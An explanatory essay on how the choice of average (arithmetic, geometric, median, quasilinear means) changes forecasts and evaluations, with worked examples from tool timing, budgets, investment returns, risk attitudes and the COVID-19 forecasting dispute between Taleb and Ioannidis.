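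Adding a third method can reverse the order of two others by average rank, which cannot happen with score ratios. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. A new method C then comes last on those three tasks and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B moves ahead although neither has changed. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of the effects of interventions, reports a win rate alongside a geometric-mean skill score and notes that the win rate depends on which models take part.

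### One set of task times, three different effects

Lijo's hypothetical tool, which raised the geometric mean time but cut the total, has a third possible effect if an analyst averages the ratios for individual tasks. Let T be the time a task takes without the tool, lognormal with σ = 1. With the tool, the logarithm of the time is

ln T + 0.1 − 0.3(ln T − μ) + v,

where μ is the mean of ln T and v is normal noise with standard deviation 0.3. The ratio of the time with the tool to the time without it is therefore lognormal. Its logarithm has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3² × 1 + 0.3² = 0.18. Three ways of averaging give three answers:

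| Summary | Calculation | Effect of the tool on time |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the ratios | e^0.1 | +10.5% |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | e^(0.1 + 0.18/2) | +20.9% |
| Ratio of the mean times | e^(0.1 + (0.58 − 1)/2) | −10.4% |

In the last row, 0.58 is the variance of the log times with the tool (0.7² + 0.3²). Lijo confirmed all three figures by simulating a million tasks.

A task of median length takes about 10% longer with the tool. A task a quarter as long takes about 67% longer, and a task four times as long takes about 27% less time. Ignoring noise, the tool saves time only on tasks more than 1.4 times as long as the median. These are 37% of the tasks but account for 75% of the hours, so total time falls.

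The arithmetic mean of the ratios is the hardest of the three to defend because it depends on which condition the analyst puts in the denominator, as in Fleming and Wallace's problem. If the ratios are inverted, the average ratio of the time without the tool to the time with it is e^(−0.1 + 0.09) = 0.99. The original average suggests that the tool adds 21% to the time, but the inverted one suggests that doing without it saves only 1%. Inverting the ratios turns the other two summaries into their reciprocals.

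Lijo recommends the ratio of means because managers want to know how many hours the tool saves. The arithmetic mean of ratios also requires two completion times for the same task, which METR could not collect in its trial of AI coding tools. Forecast evaluators can calculate all three summaries because every method can forecast the same outcomes.

A similar pattern occurred in a real experiment on code editing by seven AI models. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, tested whether models use fewer tokens, the units of text they process and are billed for, when a reviewer's comments quote the relevant lines of code. Quoting lengthens the request but can shorten the answer. Total token use rose for every model on files of up to 100 lines. On longer files, it fell for four of the seven models, by up to 18%.

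Lamberti reports both the geometric mean of the ratios for the 36 tasks and the ratio of total tokens. The change in the total was lower than the typical change for every model, because long files dominate the total. Lamberti treats the geometric mean as the main result because the experiment is about tasks in general, and a few long ones would otherwise determine the result. For questions about the bill for a whole workload, Lamberti uses the total.

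## Choosing the target for a given use

Forecasters can choose a target as Lamberti chose a summary, by asking what the user will do with the number.

### Budgets and other totals

A budget adds up forecasts of separate items. The arithmetic mean suits this use because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means:

E[y₁ + y₂] = E[y₁] + E[y₂].

The rule holds for any distributions with finite means, whether or not the items are related. The other averages have no such rule. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* shows this by extending its gamma example to two products, each with mean sales of 2. The table gives the best forecasts under three error measures.

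| Error measure | Each product | Sum of the two forecasts | Total, independent sales | Total, correlation 0.78 | Total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| Percentage error | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

Only with the forecasts for squared error does the sum of the forecasts for two products equal the forecast for their total sales. For percentage error, if the two products' sales are independent, the best forecast of the total is almost twice the sum of the best forecasts for each product.

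The correlation determines how skewed the total is. If both products always sold the same amount, the total would be twice one product's sales and its median would be exactly 3.356. When one product's good months offset the other's bad ones, the total varies less, and its median and percentage-error optimum move towards the mean of 4.

A retail store orders from daily forecasts for each product, while a regional warehouse needs weekly totals, and planners usually want the two to agree. The commentary argues that a company has to choose between forecasts that add up and the lowest possible percentage error. It recommends squared error when the forecasts must add up. Any other Bregman function would also work, because it also targets the mean.

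The mean of each item is the right input even for a manager who wants a 50% chance of staying within the total budget, provided the items are numerous and independent. For 100 independent projects from the example distribution, the total has a mean of 16,487 and a median only about 1% lower, whereas the 100 medians add up to 10,000. Adding up the projects' 95% quantiles gives about 51,800, far more than the total's 95% quantile of about 20,000. If one common cause drives all the costs up and down together, the total is as skewed as a single project, and its median and 95% quantile are 10,000 and about 51,800.

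### Quantities that compound

Growth compounds over several years. Suppose a fund is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 40% in a year. The growth factors, 1.6 and 0.6, have an arithmetic mean of 1.10 and a geometric mean of about 0.98. One good year and one bad year turn $100 into $96, the same result as two years of growth at the geometric mean.

Compounding the arithmetic mean still gives the expected final value if the years are independent. Over two years, four equally likely sequences turn $100 into $256, $96, $96 or $36. The mean of these amounts is $121, or $100 × 1.10², and the median is $96. So even for a quantity that compounds, the forecaster has to know whether the user wants the expected result or the typical one.

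*The Well-meaning Economist* uses central banks as an example of when the geometric mean is appropriate. Because price rises compound, a bank with a long-run inflation objective needs the geometric mean of short-run inflation to match that objective. In developed countries, the choice of mean makes little difference because inflation varies little. For example, years of 1% and 3% inflation have an arithmetic mean of 2% and a geometric mean of 1.995%.

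For shares, the arithmetic and geometric means give very different long-term forecasts. Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2003), in *Geometric or Arithmetic Mean*, calculate that the S&P 500 index of large American companies had a geometric average return of 10.51% a year from 1926 to 2001 and an arithmetic average return of 12.49%, both as continuously compounded rates. The difference is close to half the variance of the yearly returns, as the lognormal formula predicts. Over 40 years, compounding at the arithmetic rate gives a forecast 2.2 times as large as compounding at the geometric rate.

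The arithmetic mean is also simpler to use when investors combine assets. A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its assets' expected returns, but geometric returns do not combine this way. Suppose an investor splits money equally between two independent funds like the one above and restores the equal split every year. Each fund's geometric mean is a loss of 2% a year, but the portfolio's is a gain of 3.8%, because the funds' bad years often fall at different times. McCulloch (2003), in *Geometric Return and Portfolio Analysis*, warns of such counterintuitive results in projections for New Zealand's state superannuation fund.

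### Forecasting a portfolio from past returns

Finance textbooks tell investors to forecast a portfolio's value by compounding at the arithmetic mean return, while many practitioners prefer the geometric mean. Jacquier, Kane and Marcus show that neither generally gives an unbiased forecast when the investor has to estimate the mean from past data.

Suppose the yearly growth factors are independent and lognormal, with log mean μ and log standard deviation σ. If y is the value of $1 after H years, then E[y] = e^((μ + σ²/2)H). The investor estimates μ by m, the average log growth over the past T years, which has variance σ²/T. Compounding at the arithmetic rate gives the forecast x = e^((m + σ²/2)H). Because H multiplies the error in m, the logarithm of the forecast has variance σ²H²/T. By the lognormal formula for the mean,

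E[x] = E[y] × e^(σ²H²/(2T)).

The forecast is too high on average, even though m itself is unbiased. Lowering the yearly rate by σ²H/(2T) cancels the bias:

m + σ²/2 − σ²H/(2T) = (1 − H/T)(m + σ²/2) + (H/T)m.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the arithmetic rate, m + σ²/2, and the geometric rate, m. With a short horizon and a long history, the arithmetic rate gets almost all the weight. When the horizon equals the length of the history, the geometric rate gets all the weight. When the horizon is longer than the history, the unbiased rate is lower than both.

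For 78 years of Canadian share returns and a horizon of 40 years, the formula gives the geometric rate a weight of 40/78, or 51%. The forecast value of $1 is $11.90 at the arithmetic rate, $6.80 at the geometric rate and $9.00 at the unbiased rate. For an index of emerging markets with 13.6 years of data, the forecasts are $85.70, $26.60 and $2.70, in the same order.

An unbiased forecast can still be poor. Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2004), in *Optimal Estimation of the Risk Premium for the Long Run and Asset Allocation*, find that the forecast with the lowest mean squared error gives the arithmetic rate a weight of 1 − 3H/T, while the unbiased forecast gives it 1 − H/T. The next table applies their formulas to a 60-year history and a 40-year horizon, with m = 0.10 and σ = 0.20. The last two columns are multiples of the true expected value.

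| Compounding rate | Yearly rate | Forecast value of $1 | Average forecast | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 12.0% | $122 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| Unbiased | 10.7% | $71 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Geometric | 10.0% | $55 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| Lowest squared error | 8.0% | $25 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

The unbiased forecast is less accurate than the biased geometric one. Even the most accurate of the four is only slightly better than a forecast of zero, which would have an error of 1.00. Sixty years of returns are of very little help in estimating the expected value of a portfolio 40 years ahead.

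The sample period can affect a forecast as much as the choice of average. For German shares, the unbiased 40-year forecast for $1 invested is $9.60 using 145 years of data and $36.70 using only the most recent 82 years.

All four forecasts in the table estimate the expected value, which may not be what a saver wants to know. If μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.20 were known for certain, $1 would have an expected value of $122 after 40 years, but only a 26% chance of reaching that amount. The median would be $55. A saver who wants a forecast that is equally likely to be too high or too low should compound at the geometric rate. Under the lognormal assumptions, that forecast needs no correction for the length of the history or the horizon, because the errors in ln x are symmetric around μH.

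### The typical case

The median is the target when the user wants to know the typical case or wants a forecast that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The arithmetic mean of the example distribution would mislead a customer who asks how long a repair usually takes, since 69% of repairs would be faster. The geometric mean is a safe substitute for the median only if the logarithms of the outcomes are roughly symmetric. In any Pareto distribution they are skewed, and only 37% of outcomes exceed the geometric mean.

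The median is a poor guide to changes that affect only the extremes. Suppose patients' costs follow the example distribution and a hospital halves the cost of its most expensive tenth of patients. The total bill falls by about a fifth, but the median stays at 100.

### Averages as certainty equivalents

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function u, which measures how much a person values each outcome. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain outcome y is the sure amount x that the person values equally:

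u(x) = E[u(y)], so x = u⁻¹(E[u(y)]).

Gorajek points out in *The Well-meaning Economist* that the certainty equivalent is a quasilinear mean, with the utility function as the transformation. Choosing an average therefore amounts to choosing an attitude to risk. For a person with an even chance of earning $50,000 or $200,000, the certainty equivalent is the arithmetic mean, $125,000, if the person is indifferent to risk. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of income is worth the same, it is the geometric mean, $100,000.

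Munroe and colleagues show that maximising the power mean M_p is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a relative risk aversion of 1 − p. Relative risk aversion is a standard measure of how strongly a person dislikes proportional risks, and it is 0 for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 2 for the harmonic mean. If the example distribution described incomes, the certainty equivalents would be 164.9, 100 and 60.7. The same number can instead measure a government's dislike of inequality between people, and the formula is the same under both interpretations.

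Gorajek uses this reasoning to choose targets for public policy. Western governments show through taxes and benefits that they dislike income inequality, so a mean that gives less weight to high incomes, such as the geometric mean, suits research on earnings. However, the aversion to inequality that the geometric mean implies may be too strong or too weak. If all patients receive equally effective care, a government that funds health care has no reason to prefer two flu patients who cost $5,000 each to one who costs $3,000 and one who costs $7,000, so it should use the arithmetic mean.

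Risk aversion does not justify the geometric mean as a forecast of costs, because it raises the certainty equivalent of a cost, whereas it lowers that of a gain. A company that fears large bills would accept a sure cost above the expected one, which is why companies buy insurance. In the example distribution, the geometric mean is 39% below the expected cost, so it would be the certainty equivalent of a company that prefers risk. If the harm from a bill is proportional to its square, the certainty equivalent is the quadratic mean, 271.8.

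A single decision can require two averages. Munroe and colleagues describe a planner who sets a price to maximise the average logarithm of consumption minus the cost of production. The benefit depends on the geometric mean of demand, and the cost depends on the arithmetic mean.

### The arithmetic mean as a default

Many economists use the arithmetic mean without linking it to a decision. *The Well-meaning Economist* collects their reasons. Santos Silva and Tenreyro interpret economic models as statements about expected values. Petersen wrote in 2017 that coefficients for the geometric mean are rarely of substantive interest. Mitnik and Grusky accepted that the geometric mean might matter in some circumstances but knew of nobody who had argued for it. Granger wrote in 1999 that most forecasting research uses squared error largely for mathematical convenience. By contrast, Olivier, Johnson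 and Marshall recommended the geometric mean in 2008 for medical data whose logarithms are closer to a normal distribution than the raw values.

Gorajek replies that the convenience extends to every quasilinear mean, because an analyst can transform the data, apply the standard methods for arithmetic means and reverse the transformation. For example, exponentiating the endpoints of a confidence interval for E[ln y] gives a confidence interval for the geometric mean. Economic theory does not determine the choice either, because a model that correctly predicts the arithmetic mean of y also predicts the geometric mean of e^y. If the right choice is not clear from the application, Gorajek suggests estimating several averages and comparing the results.

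Publishers have a better reason than convenience to report the arithmetic mean by default. Only the arithmetic mean gives the right expected total when a reader multiplies it by a number of cases, and publishers rarely know which readers will do this. This reason does not apply when readers take the published figure for a typical value.

### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

Some researchers argue that no single number is an acceptable forecast for certain quantities. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2020) introduced a debate about COVID-19 in which this view was central. Both sides thought the forecasts had failed. Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but found these unreliable and too pessimistic, while Taleb objected to basing decisions on any single-number forecast.

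Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, build on an earlier analysis of 72 historical epidemics, in which the estimated tail exponent for the number of deaths was below 1. The mean is infinite at such an exponent, so they call these quantities unforecastable. They advise treating any exponent up to 2.5 the same way in practice, because averages converge too slowly.

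They also explain how ordinary uncertainty about growth can produce such tails. Suppose the growth rate r over some period has an exponential distribution with P(r > s) = e^(−λs). The number of deaths is proportional to e^r, and

P(e^r > t) = P(r > ln t) = t^(−λ),

which is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent λ. Taleb and colleagues simulate a million values with λ = ½, and a single value dominates the result. They conclude that planners should study extremes instead of averages, as the Netherlands does when it designs its dykes.

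Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, give examples of large misses. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the state of Georgia reopening, and 896 people died. But they reject the charge that forecasters rely on single numbers, saying that serious modellers use the whole predictive distribution when it is skewed. They also raise three objections to planning for extremes:

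- The 72 epidemics are the most famous in history, and thousands of smaller outbreaks probably went unrecorded.
- As data about a new disease accumulate, its course becomes more predictable, and extreme scenarios become less relevant.
- There is no single worst case to plan for. A planner has to choose between, say, a 0.1% and a 0.001% chance, and has to consider extreme harms from the countermeasures too.

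Taleb and colleagues answer the first objection by saying that they analyze only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random selections of 30 of the 72 give similar exponents. This shows that the estimate does not depend on a few epidemics. It does not show what would happen if the historical record systematically missed smaller epidemics, although these matter more for the average toll than for the shape of the extreme tail.

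To see what "unforecastable" means here, suppose deaths in epidemics that kill at least 1,000 people follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 0.5. The median is 4,000 deaths. The mean is 5.7 million if no epidemic can kill more than 8 billion people, and 1.8 million if the limit is 800 million. With the 8 billion limit, almost 99% of epidemics kill fewer people than the mean. The median is easy to state but useless for deciding how much to spend on prevention, and the mean depends on a limit that we cannot learn from past epidemics.

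This supports Taleb and colleagues on the toll of a future, unknown epidemic. It applies much less to next week's hospital admissions in an epidemic already under way, where the range of plausible outcomes is far narrower. Taleb and colleagues reply that more knowledge may change the scale of a pandemic but not the shape of its tail. That may be true of the final toll, but hospitals can still use a short-term forecast.

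Short-term forecasts also had a mixed record. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two thirds of the models failed to beat a forecast of no change in case numbers. The comparison used mean absolute percentage error, whose bias towards low forecasts may have helped the no-change forecast while cases were rising. Taleb and colleagues add that a frightening forecast can lead people to act and so prevent the outcome it predicted, a problem that no error measure removes.

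### Publishing the whole distribution

A forecaster who publishes a predictive distribution does not have to guess how people will use it. Each user can calculate the mean for a budget, the median for a value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, or a high quantile for a safety margin. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) gives another reason to ask for more than a point forecast. The errors of experts' point forecasts appear to be so heavy-tailed that averaging many experts' forecasts may not produce a stable answer.

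Forecast distributions can also be wrong. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams and reports that intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half of them while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. The distributions were least reliable during these periods, when hospitals most needed them. Because the teams published intervals, evaluators could measure this overconfidence, which they could not have done with single-number forecasts.

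Taleb and colleagues doubt that distributions solve the problem for heavy-tailed quantities, because past data contain too few extremes to show the tail, and a small error in a tail probability can mean a huge error in the expected loss. Many forecasting projects collect only a set of quantiles, often up to 99%, which can make this worse because the quantiles don't show how large the top 1% of outcomes may be. Those outcomes contribute 9% of the arithmetic mean in the example distribution and 46% in a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 1.2. A forecaster whose users need totals should therefore publish the mean alongside the quantiles.

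Separate distributions for each item are also not always enough to forecast a total. In the gamma example, each product's distribution stays the same, but the median of their total ranges from 3.420 to 3.828 depending on the correlation. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* therefore recommends forecasting the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of outcomes. Joint forecasts are harder to score. The commentary notes that the common log score, which rewards a forecaster for assigning high probability to what happens, can rate a distribution whose parts do not add up above the correct one.

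Many users will still read only one or two numbers, so forecasters should say which statistic each number is. For the example distribution, a short cost forecast could give a median of 100, a mean of 165 and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 360.
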